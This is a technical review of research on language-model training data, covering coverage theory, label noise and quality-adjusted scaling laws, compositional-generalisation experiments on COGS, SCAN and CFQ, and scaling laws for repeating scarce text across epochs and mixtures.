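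In best-of-*N* sampling, a model produces *N* responses and a checker keeps the best one. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the solution, 100 attempts include it 9.5% of the time and 3,000 attempts include it 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if Cov_*M* is at most one half, 2*M* ln(1/ε) attempts bring the success rate to within Cov_*M* + ε of π's. For *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is about 921 attempts. Conversely, for any model there is some task on which best-of-*N* falls short of π by at least half of Cov_2*N*. They do not prove that reinforcement learning needs the same condition.

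Low loss guarantees good coverage, but the guarantee can be very weak. The excess loss is the average of ln(π/π̂) over whole responses, so a few responses to which the model gives almost no probability can dominate it. Suppose an answer is correct for 1 prompt in 10,000, and nothing in the prompts indicates which ones. A training set of 5,000 examples will lack that answer about 61% of the time, and a model that matches the observed frequencies will then give it zero probability. The excess loss is then infinite, although the uncovered share of responses is only 0.0001.

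The excess loss also adds up over the tokens of a response, so it can grow with length. The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* bounds Cov_*N* by a quantity that does not explicitly depend on length, and part of this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/ln *N* as *N* grows. In this sense coverage can improve with data faster than loss does. The theorem applies to the model that fits the training data best, and the paper shows that plain gradient descent can lose this advantage on long responses.

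Chen and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers that searched for paths through graphs. As the paths grew from 8 to 24 intermediate steps, the final excess loss rose in proportion to length, but the coverage profile did not change. In another experiment, 90% of the graphs followed one rule and 10% followed the opposite rule, and the model could not determine which applied. Loss fell throughout training, but coverage improved until about the middle and then worsened as the model lost the rarer rule. The checkpoint with the lowest loss was therefore not the best for sampling many responses.

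The theory assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, and so that the training prompts adequately cover the input space. It also assumes that the corpus contains good responses often enough. If only 10% of the responses are correct, an uncovered share of ε can become a shortfall of 10ε on the task. Nobody can compute the profile directly for a real corpus, because the true probabilities of its texts are unknown.

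### Random label flips

Wrong labels have a cost even when the data cover everything. Suppose a faulty program reverses each spam label with probability *e*, whatever the message. Among messages that really are spam, a share 1 − *e* keep the right label and a share *e* get the wrong one. The wrong labels cancel an equal number of right ones, which leaves a net signal of 1 − 2*e*. The random variation from sampling does not shrink with the signal. Since it falls only as one over the square root of the number of examples, making up for the weaker signal takes 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many. The effective sample size is therefore

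*D*(1 − 2*e*)²

A million labels are equivalent to 640,000 clean ones if 10% are flipped, to 160,000 if 30% are flipped, and to none if 50% are flipped. Deleting the wrong labels would be far better than keeping them. With 10% flipped, deletion would leave 900,000 clean examples. Keeping the 100,000 wrong labels has the same effect as losing 360,000 examples, so each wrong label does as much harm as losing 3.6 examples.

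Subramanyam and colleagues derive the same factor from a training method that corrects for a known flip rate *e*. The correction divides by 1 − 2*e*, which multiplies the variance of the loss by 1/(1 − 2*e*)². The result describes how guarantees on error scale, so flipped labels may harm a particular model less than the factor suggests.

It also depends on the flips being random. If the program marked every newsletter as spam, more data would reinforce the wrong rule. Random errors do less harm when there are many possible answers, because they spread over all the wrong ones and rarely outnumber the right one. The formula therefore probably overstates the harm from random errors in next-token prediction and understates the harm from systematic errors.

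### A scaling law with a term for quality

Subramanyam and colleagues add data quality *Q* to the Chinchilla formula:

*L* = *A*/*N*^*a* + *B*/(*D*^*b* *Q*^*g*) + *E*

*N* is again the number of parameters. For clean data, *Q* = 1 and the formula reduces to the original. A larger *g* means errors harm performance more.

To fit the law, they corrupted between 0 and 50% of the examples in an English–German translation dataset and a language-modelling dataset, then tested the models on clean text. They replaced half the tokens in each corrupted translation pair with blanks, and half the tokens in each corrupted language-modelling document with random ones. Each task took 63 runs, with three repeats for each combination of three dataset sizes and seven quality levels. The fits gave *g* = 0.17 and *b* = 0.25 for translation, and *g* = 0.40 and *b* = 0.40 for language modelling.

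They conclude from the low values of *g* that the effective amount of data falls more slowly than quality. But *g* describes how quality affects the loss. The exponent for effective data is *g*/*b*, as their appendix implies, which is about 0.7 for translation and 1.0 for language modelling. In language modelling, corrupting half the documents therefore had about the same effect as losing half the data, even though half the tokens in each corrupted document were intact. In translation, a corrupted pair kept about a quarter of its value.

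The language-modelling runs also show where the law fits poorly. The table compares the rise in loss from corrupting half the documents, averaged over the repeats, with the rise the fitted law predicts.

| Training tokens | Loss, clean data | Loss, half corrupted | Rise | Predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.40 | 4.70 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 1 billion | 3.82 | 3.95 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 10 billion | 3.58 | 3.67 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

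More data reduced the harm from the errors, but at the largest dataset size the reduction was smaller than the law predicts. This is possibly because a model trained on random tokens learns to assign them some probability, which would keep its loss on clean text higher however much data it had. The law excludes this effect because its *E* does not depend on *Q*. It also has no term linking *Q* and *N*, so it cannot represent junk text taking up part of a small model's capacity. Each task used only one model size, so the runs could not test for this. The fitted *g* also depended on training settings, falling from 0.40 to 0.18 when the team raised the learning rate fivefold.

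Subramanyam and colleagues also claim that *g* is about 2 for flipped labels, on the grounds that *Q*² approximates the factor (1 − 2*e*)². With *Q* = 1 − *e*, the exact factor is (2*Q* − 1)², and *Q*² is a poor match for it:

| Quality *Q* | Exact factor, (2*Q* − 1)² | *Q*² | *Q*⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

For nearly clean data, the correct exponent on *Q* is 4, and it rises as quality falls. When 30% of labels are flipped, *Q*² overstates the effective sample threefold. The exponent of 4 applies to the effective amount of data, so the matching *g* in the law is 4*b*, or about 1.6 with the language-modelling value of *b*. The measured *g* of 0.40 does not contradict this, because neither experiment flipped labels between two possible answers.

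## Experiments on artificial tasks

It is hard to measure with web text how many combinations of familiar parts an ordinary network must see before it can handle the rest. Contamination is one obstacle. Another is that a larger sample of web text increases the number of distinct sentences, kinds of sentence and combinations all at once. In artificial tasks, researchers generate every example, so they can change the number of distinct examples, the coverage of combinations or the amount of repetition while keeping the other two fixed. The models are also usually small enough to train hundreds of times.

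### SCAN, COGS and CFQ

Experiments of this kind often use the same three test sets. In SCAN (Lake and Baroni, 2018), a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In one version, the training data contain "jump" only as a command by itself, and the test uses it in longer commands.

COGS, by Kim and Linzen (2020), tests whether models can translate English sentences into logical formulas. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula describes an act of eating, with the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. Some test sentences put a familiar word in a new role, such as "hedgehog" as an object when training used it only as a subject. Others put a familiar type of phrase in a new role. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" are always objects in training, but the test includes sentences like "The pizza in the oven burned", where the phrase is the subject.

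Keysers and colleagues (2020) created CFQ, a task in which the model turns questions into database queries. They chose training and test sets that contain similar parts but combine them as differently as possible.

### Distinct examples or covered pairs

Henry (2026), in *Diversity Drives, Coverage Follows*, used COGS to test whether it helps to cover more of the test's combinations in training. Pair coverage is the share of pairs in the test data that also occur in the training data. A pair is two elements that occur together in one example, such as "cat" and the role of the one who sees. Henry compared pair coverage with the number of distinct examples and with exposure, the number of training passes over each example. Henry calls the number of distinct examples "diversity", but it is closer to a measure of scale because it does not reflect how much the examples differ.

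The model was T5-small, which has about 60 million parameters. The table gives the share of fully correct answers on the easier of two COGS test sets.

| Distinct examples | Higher-coverage set | Lower-coverage set | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 against 200 | 34.1% | 7.9% | +26.2 |
| 200 each, one set chosen for coverage | 3.9% (97% of pairs) | 7.9% (44% of pairs) | −4.0 |
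| 200 each, both random | 6.3% (54% of pairs) | 5.9% (39% of pairs) | +0.4 |
| 1,000 each, both random | 29.2% (82% of pairs) | 29.6% (70% of pairs) | −0.4 |
| 2,000 each, both random | 31.8% (87% of pairs) | 31.9% (77% of pairs) | −0.1 |

The first comparison seemed to show a large benefit from coverage, but the high-coverage set also had about twenty times as many distinct examples, because the other set repeated 200 examples 20 times each to reach the same length. When both sets had 200 distinct examples, the one chosen for coverage did worse. The selection program had favoured structurally unusual sentences. For the third comparison, Henry drew 1,000 random samples and kept those with especially high or low coverage but typical sentence depth and length. The difference between high and low coverage almost disappeared.

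Henry therefore splits the original 26.2-point gap into +30.2 from more distinct examples, −4.3 from atypical selection and +0.4 from coverage. These parts are differences between successive experiments, so they must add up to the original gap, and their sum is not further evidence. Stronger evidence comes from a set with 97% of the pairs but only 200 distinct examples, which scored 3.9%, so covering nearly all the pairs was clearly not enough.

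The estimated effect of atypical selection, −4.3 points, is uncertain. Henry later found that in the early experiments the training program had replayed the examples in the same order on every pass. Fixing this and a second bug moved one result for 200 examples by 2.4 points, more than half the size of that estimate. An error of that size is small compared with the 30-point effect of distinct examples.

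### More examples and more passes

Henry next varied the number of distinct examples from 50 to 4,000 while keeping the length of the training set at 4,000. Accuracy rose from 0.7% with 50 examples to 7.9% with 200, 27.6% with 1,000 and 33.2% with 4,000. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at about 35%. The second bug had made the program choose these examples for coverage instead of at random, but repeat runs with random selection at 1,000 and 4,000 examples scored within one percentage point of the originals.

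A grid of 120 runs then separated the effect of the number of distinct examples from the effect of exposure, meaning the number of passes over them. It combined six dataset sizes, from 100 to 4,000 examples, with four exposure levels, from 100 to 6,400 passes, with five runs for each combination. Models that made 400 passes over 4,000 examples got 33.7% of answers right. Those that made 6,400 passes over 200 examples got 1.9% right, although they received 80% as much training. Partial η², which compares the variation due to one factor with the unexplained variation, was 0.88 for distinct examples and 0.20 for exposure.

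The number of passes mattered most in the middle of the grid, where runs with identical settings split into two groups. With 1,000 examples and 400 passes, four of the five models averaged 29.9% and the fifth scored 0.1%. With 500 examples, two of the five models rose above near-zero scores after 400 passes, and all five did after 1,600. More passes made a model more likely to find a useful solution but had little effect on how good that solution was.

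To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, Henry trained a 12-million-parameter transformer from scratch on SCAN, CFQ and two related datasets, ReCOGS (a version of COGS with cleaner notation) and gSCAN (which sets SCAN-like commands in a grid world). These models seldom or never produced a fully correct answer, so the comparison uses the share of correct output tokens.

| Dataset | Distinct examples | Correct output tokens |
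|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 500 → 2,000 | 40.6% → 43.3% |
| ReCOGS | 500 → 2,000 | 46.2% → 52.1% |
| gSCAN | 500 → 2,000 | 18.3% → 25.8% |
| CFQ | 2,000 → 20,000 | 10.7% → 10.6% |

Having more distinct examples helped on three of the four datasets, and on all three it mattered more than exposure. The gains were modest, and on gSCAN accuracy fell at 1,000 examples before it rose. On CFQ, ten times as many examples made no difference. Henry suggests that the model may have been too small, or that a better measure of CFQ's pairs might reveal an effect. Testing the second idea would need new runs, because accuracy barely differed between the existing training sets and a new measure would not change that.

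Henry's software also counts pairs differently across datasets. In COGS it links entities to their roles in an event, but in CFQ it only records which tokens occur in the same query. Henry warns against ranking the datasets by how much they benefit from more examples, and with five runs per setting, no two datasets differed reliably in that benefit.

### New kinds of structure

More examples of the same kinds bring accuracy on COGS to only about a third, but examples of new kinds might do better. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) tested this in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, using the phrases that move from object to subject. They define type diversity as the number of different grammatical rules that build a phrase of a given type. For example, one rule builds both "a cat" and "the mice", and another builds "a cat on a mat". Adding relative clauses therefore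 increases the type diversity of noun phrases, but adding new nouns does not.

Training on the original kinds of noun phrase gave an accuracy of about 2%, and enlarging the training set by 60% with sentences of the same kinds did not improve it. The team then added new kinds of noun phrase one at a time, but never the combination used in the test. Each row below includes the additions from the rows above it.

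| Addition to the training set | Accuracy on the new combination |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7% |
| Participle phrases in subjects ("a dog eating a bone") | 6.2% |
| Participle phrases in objects | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented noun-phrase structures | 92.4% |

Verb tenses do not diversify noun phrases, and the small gain they brought was well within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 18 points in the row for relative clauses.

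The added structures seem to help partly through the positions they cover, not only through their number. In a preliminary experiment with the original COGS notation, accuracy was 0.2% when participle phrases appeared only in subjects and 32% when they appeared in both subjects and objects. A structure that occurs in both roles is a clue that noun phrases are interchangeable.

Moisio and colleagues also built 120 versions of SCAN, nearly all about the same size, and trained 14 small transformers on each. They varied the number of verbs, verb phrases and whole commands. At each level, accuracy on a held-out item rose from at most about 3% to between 60% and 90% as the training data included more items of the same type. Unrelated variety could lower accuracy. With 90 extra verbs in the data, adding 90 kinds of verb phrase reduced accuracy on the held-out verb from 93% to 76%, probably because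 a training set of fixed size then had fewer examples of each item.

These results conflict with those from CFQ, where Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy falls as compound divergence rises. Compound divergence is the difference between the combinations in the training data and those in the test data. In the SCAN experiments, accuracy rose with divergence. Keysers and colleagues had increased divergence by moving the test further from the training data, whereas Moisio and colleagues kept the test fixed and broadened the training data. Higher divergence can therefore mean either a harder test or a better training set, so it does not predict generalisation on its own.

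### When coverage matters

Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) found an effect of coverage in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*. Their models apply a series of functions to strings of letters, for example sorting the letters and then keeping only the vowels. Six functions can be applied in 720 different orders, and the team trained models on some orders and tested them on others.

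Module coverage describes how well the positions of the functions in training match their positions in the test. For sequences of *k* functions, the team measures the mismatch as

*D* = (1/*k*) × Σ KL(test distribution at position *i* ‖ training distribution at position *i*), summed over the *k* positions

KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. Here it is large when functions often appear at positions in the test where they rarely appeared in training. As the divergence *D* rose, accuracy fell steadily, both for models that gave only the final string and for models that also wrote out every intermediate string.

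This experiment at first had the same weakness as Henry's, because skewing the positions also cut the number of distinct orders in training from 360 to 50. Pruthi and colleagues therefore trained further models on equally few orders without the skew. The effect of coverage became smaller but remained significant for ordinary string functions, and hardly changed for functions that swap letters according to a random table. Skewing which functions came next to each other gave a result closer to Henry's: with the random tables, accuracy held up except when the mismatch was extreme.

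Robot experiments also show a benefit from covering pairs. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a robot that puts one of four objects into one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons, giving 64 tasks. After training on 16 tasks that together included every pair of choices exactly once, the robot succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48. Training on all 64 tasks gave a success rate of 78.6% overall. When demonstrations were scarce, the 16-task set did better than the full set because it provided more demonstrations of each task.

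With the number of training tasks fixed, success on a new task rose with the number of its pairs that had appeared in training. The effect was clearest with 12 or fewer training tasks, which could cover at most 12 of the 16 possible pairings of objects and containers (75%).

Henry's data do not rule out such an effect. With 1,000 or more examples, every COGS training set in the coverage comparisons had about 70% of the pairs or more, and the sets differed by only 10 to 12 percentage points. Coverage was lower only in sets of 200 examples, and models trained on those sets got about 6% of answers right, so there was little generalisation for coverage to improve. The positive results come mostly from larger gaps, where many pairs are missing or functions appear in positions that were rare in training. The theoretical condition of compositional support also concerns parts that are entirely missing.

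A companion post to Henry's *Diversity Drives, Coverage Follows* concludes only that overall pair coverage had no detectable effect in the range tested, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. The post leaves open whether adding examples of rare pairs would help. A test with at least 1,000 COGS examples and coverage well below 70% would show whether the benefit appears there too. For image models, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) attributes compositional generalisation to both diversity and coverage of combinations rather than to scale alone.

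### Why diversity needs training time

Varied data can also slow learning. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) studied this with 100 artificial facts, each an arbitrary pair of tokens that stands for something like a country and its capital. The facts appeared in 50-token sequences built from 10 templates. Each template leaves two places for the fact and fills the rest with random tokens that follow its own statistical pattern.

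Diversity here was the share of templates in which each fact appeared during training, which ranged from 10% to 90%. Each fact and each template appeared about equally often at every diversity level, so only the combinations changed. The test used facts in templates where the model had never seen them.

After about 3,000 training steps, recall in new templates was best at intermediate diversity. Models trained on highly varied data were still learning slowly, even on combinations they had trained on, but by 16,000 steps they recalled facts in new templates better than the low-diversity models did. When each fact appeared in only one or two templates, further training usually did not improve recall in new templates, although recall in the familiar ones was almost perfect. It did help in a version where every template put the fact in the same two positions, which made facts easy to find. These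 results broadly agree with Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), who found, using invented biographies, that more varied wording improved factual recall.

A model that recalls facts in every template would also fit the low-diversity training data perfectly, but training settled on a different solution that fits those data equally well. To find out where training went wrong, Behnia and colleagues took a model trained on diverse data, froze everything except its output layer, and retrained that layer from scratch on low-diversity data. The model still generalised perfectly. The reverse, retraining the output layer of a low-diversity model on diverse data, barely helped. Low diversity had therefore damaged the internal representations on which the output layer depends. When the team continued training the whole of the good model on low-diversity data, its performance dropped, so good representations could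 also deteriorate later.

The runs that stayed near zero on COGS may have failed for a similar reason, since other runs with the same data and settings reached a useful solution. Wang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning on one demonstration per task raised their robot's success rate from 0.4% to 54.7% on combinations missing from its original training. One demonstration is too little to teach the movements from scratch, so the robot had probably already learned them but not when to use them.

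### Diversity and learning from the prompt

Earlier research had linked diversity to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Raventós and colleagues (2023) varied the number of pretraining tasks and found a threshold above which models could generalise through in-context learning. As with Henry's S-shaped curve, the benefit of more variety depended on how varied the data already was.

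Chan and colleagues (2022) found that in-context learning also depends on how the data are arranged. It benefited from bursts, where the same item appears several times close together, from a long tail of rare classes, and from synonyms and words with several meanings. Reddy (2024) reproduced the effects of bursts, rare classes and synonyms in a minimal network. Natural text has all these properties, but a corpus in which every item appeared equally often and at even intervals would lack bursts and the long tail of rare classes.

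### From small tasks to web-scale models

Artificial tasks can show that a property of the data causes a change in generalisation, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. Small details of notation can also have a large effect. Wu and colleagues (2023) raised accuracy on the COGS subject test from 0% to 20.5% by adding filler words and changing word order. On the same kind of test in SLOG, an extension of COGS, Moisio and colleagues reached about 35% with added participle phrases, adjectives and plurals.

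A test can also overstate generalisation when its combinations are equivalent to ones in the training data. For example, sorting a string and then picking its most common letter gives the same result as picking the letter and then sorting. Pruthi and colleagues found that models trained only on final answers relied on such equivalences. Their accuracy on new orders was near zero when no test order was equivalent to a training order, and about 80% when all of them were. With random letter tables and no equivalences, these models scored 0%, but models that also trained on the intermediate strings were almost perfect.

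The team also tested larger models. Gemma 3-1B showed the same pattern after fine-tuning on the string tasks. Llama 3-8B became substantially more accurate at predicting the output of short programs when fine-tuning included other programs that computed the same functions, and only slightly more accurate when it did not. The team did not test module coverage in either model, so the evidence on coverage still comes from small transformers.

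Pretraining makes the results harder to transfer. A web corpus contains most of the structures that COGS leaves out, and Moisio and colleagues cite work by Jabbar and colleagues (2025) in which pretrained models had no trouble with the subject test. Even T5-small had been trained on web text before Henry used it, so Henry controlled only the last stage of its training. Moisio and colleagues argue that real text is diverse enough to make new structures about as easy for models to handle as new words. They did not measure this, but they point out that English has many kinds of noun phrase, such as possessives and compound nouns, beyond the five natural ones in their data.

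Real corpora are also noisy and unbalanced, conditions that Behnia and colleagues leave to future work. The thresholds in these experiments, such as the thousand or so examples that T5-small needed, therefore cannot be used to estimate how many documents a large model needs.

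## Language model runs that vary the amount of unique text

Henry's small model gained far more from new examples than from extra passes over old ones. Developers of large language models face a similar choice, because their computing power is growing faster than the supply of text, and strict filtering reduces that supply further. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold each year, while web text grows by only 3%.

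An epoch is one full pass over a dataset. A run of four epochs over 1 billion unique tokens processes 4 billion tokens, of which 3 billion are repeats. These repeats usually improve the model less than 3 billion fresh tokens would, but they can still produce a much better model than stopping after one epoch. Studies that seem to disagree about repetition often make different comparisons.

### The four-epoch rule

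Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. In one set of runs they kept the total number of tokens fixed and changed only how many were unique. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens ended with a loss 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

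They described the declining value of repeats by replacing the token count in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens:

*D*′ = *U* + *U* *R*\*(1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))

*U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of epochs after the first, and *R*\* is a fitted constant of about 15. Training for four epochs is worth as much as one epoch on 3.7 times as much unique text. The multiple rises to 10.5 for 16 epochs and 14.9 for 40, and it never exceeds 16. These figures led to a common rule of thumb that repeating text for up to four epochs is almost as good as training on new text, and that the gains fade between about 16 and 40 epochs.

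More repetition did harm in some of the team's own runs, which this formula does not allow for. In some runs of 44 epochs, for example, the loss fell and then rose again. Those models were overfitting, fitting their training text ever more closely while getting worse at predicting new text. The team left out most such runs when fitting the formula.

### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. They compared each result with the loss that the Chinchilla formula gives if every repeated token counts as fresh. The shortfall grew faster than the number of repeats, and it was larger for bigger models and smaller corpora. The simplest version of their law adds one term:

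*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/(*U*(1 + *R*))^β + *P* *R* *N*/*U*

Repeating data still reduces the data term, but it also increases the last term, the overfitting penalty. The coefficient *P* measures how easily a given training set-up overfits.

Weight decay can reduce overfitting by shrinking all the parameters slightly at every training step, which makes it harder for a model to memorise text. The usual strength is 0.1. The table applies a fuller version of the law, with three more fitted exponents, to a model with 250 million parameters trained on 200 million unique tokens.

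| Epochs | Loss, weight decay 0.1 | Penalty included | Loss, weight decay 1.0 | Penalty included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 0 | 3.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.55 | 0.01 | 3.56 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 3.30 | 0.03 | 3.33 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 3.21 | 0.13 | 3.20 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 3.41 | 0.48 | 3.18 | 0.13 |

With the usual weight decay, a model trained for sixteen epochs is worse than one trained for four, but with the stronger setting the loss is still falling at sixteen. In the simple version of the law, raising weight decay to 1.0 cuts *P* by about 70%, from 0.0231 to 0.0071.

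Strong weight decay raised the floor *E* from 1.84 to 2.05, and in single-epoch training it gave a higher loss at every compute budget. A weight decay of 3.0 cut *P* by a factor of 29 but raised the floor to 2.79. With 400 million unique tokens, this setting was not the best choice at any budget in the study's range.

Changing the corpus affected *P* much less. *P* was 5% lower when the team repeated the experiment on FineWeb-Edu, a subset of the FineWeb web corpus that keeps only educational pages.

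The law also reverses the earlier advice on how to spend compute. Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended smaller models and more epochs than the Chinchilla formula gives. Lovelace and colleagues tested the two laws with 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute. The older law gave a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, which reached a perplexity of 19.3 (perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). A model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three epochs, as their own law prescribed, reached 17.7.

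They trace the disagreement to the older law's basic constants, which Muennighoff and colleagues took from the Chinchilla data instead of fitting them to their own runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among their single-epoch runs, compared with 99% for refitted constants. With the refitted constants, the older law also favours larger models and fewer epochs.

### Getting more from a fixed corpus

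Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. With the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of epochs. When they tuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs together for each model size, the loss fell steadily as models grew. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. The best number of epochs was 16 for the two smaller models and 8 for the two larger ones.

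Extrapolating this trend to an infinitely large model gave a loss of 3.43. Averaging the predictions of many separately trained models with 300 million parameters lowered the extrapolated limit to 3.34, or to 3.27 when each model trained for longer with less weight decay. The team estimated that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best combination of larger models and averaging. This figure compares extrapolated limits, but part of the gain is available in practice. A single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate the averaged predictions of eight kept 83% of the improvement.

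Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tuned training in a similar way for five model sizes and four corpora of 100 to 400 million tokens. In the Chinchilla formula, the terms for model size and data are separate, so moving from the smallest corpus to the largest should lower the loss equally for every model. In these runs, larger models gained more. The team's SoftQ law therefore joins the two terms:

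*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^ρ + *B*/*U*^(ρ/(1 + α)))^(α/ρ)

The first term in the brackets dominates for a small model, so extra text hardly helps, while the second term dominates for a large model. The team fitted each law to the three smaller corpora and used it to predict the losses on the largest. The typical error was 0.006 for SoftQ, 0.031 for Chinchilla and 0.033 for the law of Muennighoff and colleagues. SoftQ has no term for epochs because it describes the best result after tuning.

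Xu and colleagues also trained models on a second copy of each text with random input tokens masked. When added to strong weight decay, this improved the models as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The value of a fixed-size corpus therefore depends considerably on the training method.

### Measuring the value of a repeat

The laws so far infer the value of a repeated token from a fitted formula. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured it more directly. For each model size, they trained single-epoch models on different amounts of fresh text and plotted the losses. They could then read off *U*_eq, the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss as a repeated run. If the run processed *D* tokens in total, the average value of a repeated token is

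η = (*U*_eq − *U*)/(*D* − *U*)

An η of 1 means that repeated text is as good as fresh text. When a model with 59 million parameters was trained for four epochs on 1 billion tokens, η was 0.81, so the run was equivalent to training on about 3.4 billion fresh tokens. For a model with 1 billion parameters, η was 0.59, and the same four epochs were equivalent to about 2.8 billion fresh tokens.

In the main experiment, with models of 23 to 361 million parameters, each token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. In runs that processed up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average value of a repeated token fell to half a fresh token after four or five epochs. At 300 tokens per parameter, the same drop took about ten epochs.

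Earlier studies disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. Chai and Xiong show that this depends on whether the amount of unique text grows with the model. When every model had 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. When the amount of unique web text grew in proportion to model size, the best number stayed close to 4. The extra loss compared with fresh text depended almost entirely on *R* *N*/*U*, which also appears in Lovelace and colleagues' penalty. This quantity grows with the model if the corpus stays the same size, but changes little if the corpus grows too.

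The studies still give different advice on how to spend more compute on a fixed corpus.

| Study | Weight decay | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.1 | Increase epochs slightly faster than model size |
| Kim and colleagues | Tuned, up to 3.2 | Enlarge the model, and average several models |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 0.1 to 3.0 | Past a certain budget, use a larger model and fewer epochs |
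| Xu and colleagues | Tuned | Use strong weight decay and masked inputs, especially for large models |
| Chai and Xiong | None | Increase both together, and stop at about five or six epochs |

Much of the difference comes from weight decay. Chai and Xiong used none, and they note that the loss can keep falling beyond their stopping point with strong weight decay and averaging. They add that Lovelace and colleagues studied models that were larger relative to their data, where extra compute is better used to enlarge the model than to train for more epochs. Apart from the 2023 runs, these experiments used at most a few billion parameters and a few billion unique tokens, so the exact numbers of epochs may not hold for the largest models.

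The high value of the second epoch fits Liu and Gore's theory of scaling, and the later flattening fits Cagnetta and colleagues' theory. But Kim and colleagues lowered their estimated floor without adding any text, so the floor does not depend on the text alone.

### Order and type of text

The order of the repeats can matter as much as their number. Chai and Xiong divided a corpus into pieces and trained models on each piece several times in a row before moving to the next. The loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when models went through the whole corpus several times. Loss measured in bits per byte does not depend on how the text is split into tokens. Shuffling the pieces within each epoch changed the loss by less than 0.01.

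Repetition also did more harm with some kinds of text than with others. Chai and Xiong trained small models separately on each of seven sources. By the sixteenth epoch, the loss on computer code had risen 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen at all. Across the seven sources, the harm was greater where a few tokens made up a larger share of the text.

*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports roughly the opposite. In its experiments, the kinds of text that models predicted most easily generally supported more repetition. The designs differ, because these runs repeated one high-quality source within a larger mixture and kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed. The best number of repeats was also lower when the learning rate began to fall earlier in training. There is not yet a reliable way to tell from a text's predictability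 how often a model can reuse it.

### Mixing scarce and plentiful text

Developers rarely repeat a whole corpus and more often mix a small source, such as text in a minority language, with plentiful web text and repeat only the small source. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied this in more than 2,000 runs with models of 101 to 805 million parameters. In a typical run, the scarce source was German and the plentiful one was English.

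The best number of repeats of the German text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20, well above the four-epoch rule. Sedova and colleagues attribute the higher number to the steady supply of fresh English text, which acts as regularisation. Larger models began to overfit the German text sooner but reached a lower loss before doing so.

Results from a small model do not reliably show how often to repeat a source when training a larger one. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) repeated a source of 100 million tokens that supplied 80% of the training text. On a mathematical and scientific corpus, 16 repeats were better than 8 for a model with 50 million parameters. For a model with 520 million parameters, 8 repeats gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16, with half as many training tokens. The direction of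 this difference was the same in all twelve paired runs.

Their remedy is to use small models only to shortlist repeat counts. They trained models with 35, 50 and 80 million parameters at seven repeat counts, fitted how the results changed with model size, and kept the three counts that looked best for a larger model. On medical and legal text, the shortlist contained the best of the seven counts at both 200 and 520 million parameters. Reusing the best count from the 80-million-parameter models would have raised the loss at 520 million parameters by 0.85 on medical text and 2.49 on legal text.

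### Repetition mismatch

Developers often choose a data mixture by testing several in short runs and using the best one in the full run. Short runs can mislead even when the model is the right size, and *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can happen when one source is scarce.

One study mixed the 117 million high-quality tokens of WikiText with plentiful web text from FineWeb. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters and a full run of 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15% WikiText, which meant 4.8 passes through WikiText. A trial one sixteenth as long, with the same mixture, covers less than a third of WikiText. Even a trial on WikiText alone makes only two passes, too few for repetition to do much harm. The best mixture in the short trial was all WikiText, which would mean 32 passes in the full run.

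The fix is to shrink the sources along with the run. A trial one sixteenth as long uses only one sixteenth of the WikiText documents, so each mixture repeats them as often as it would in the full run. In trials of this length, the error in the recommended share of web text fell from 85 percentage points to 10. With medical abstracts in place of WikiText, it fell from 70 points to 15.

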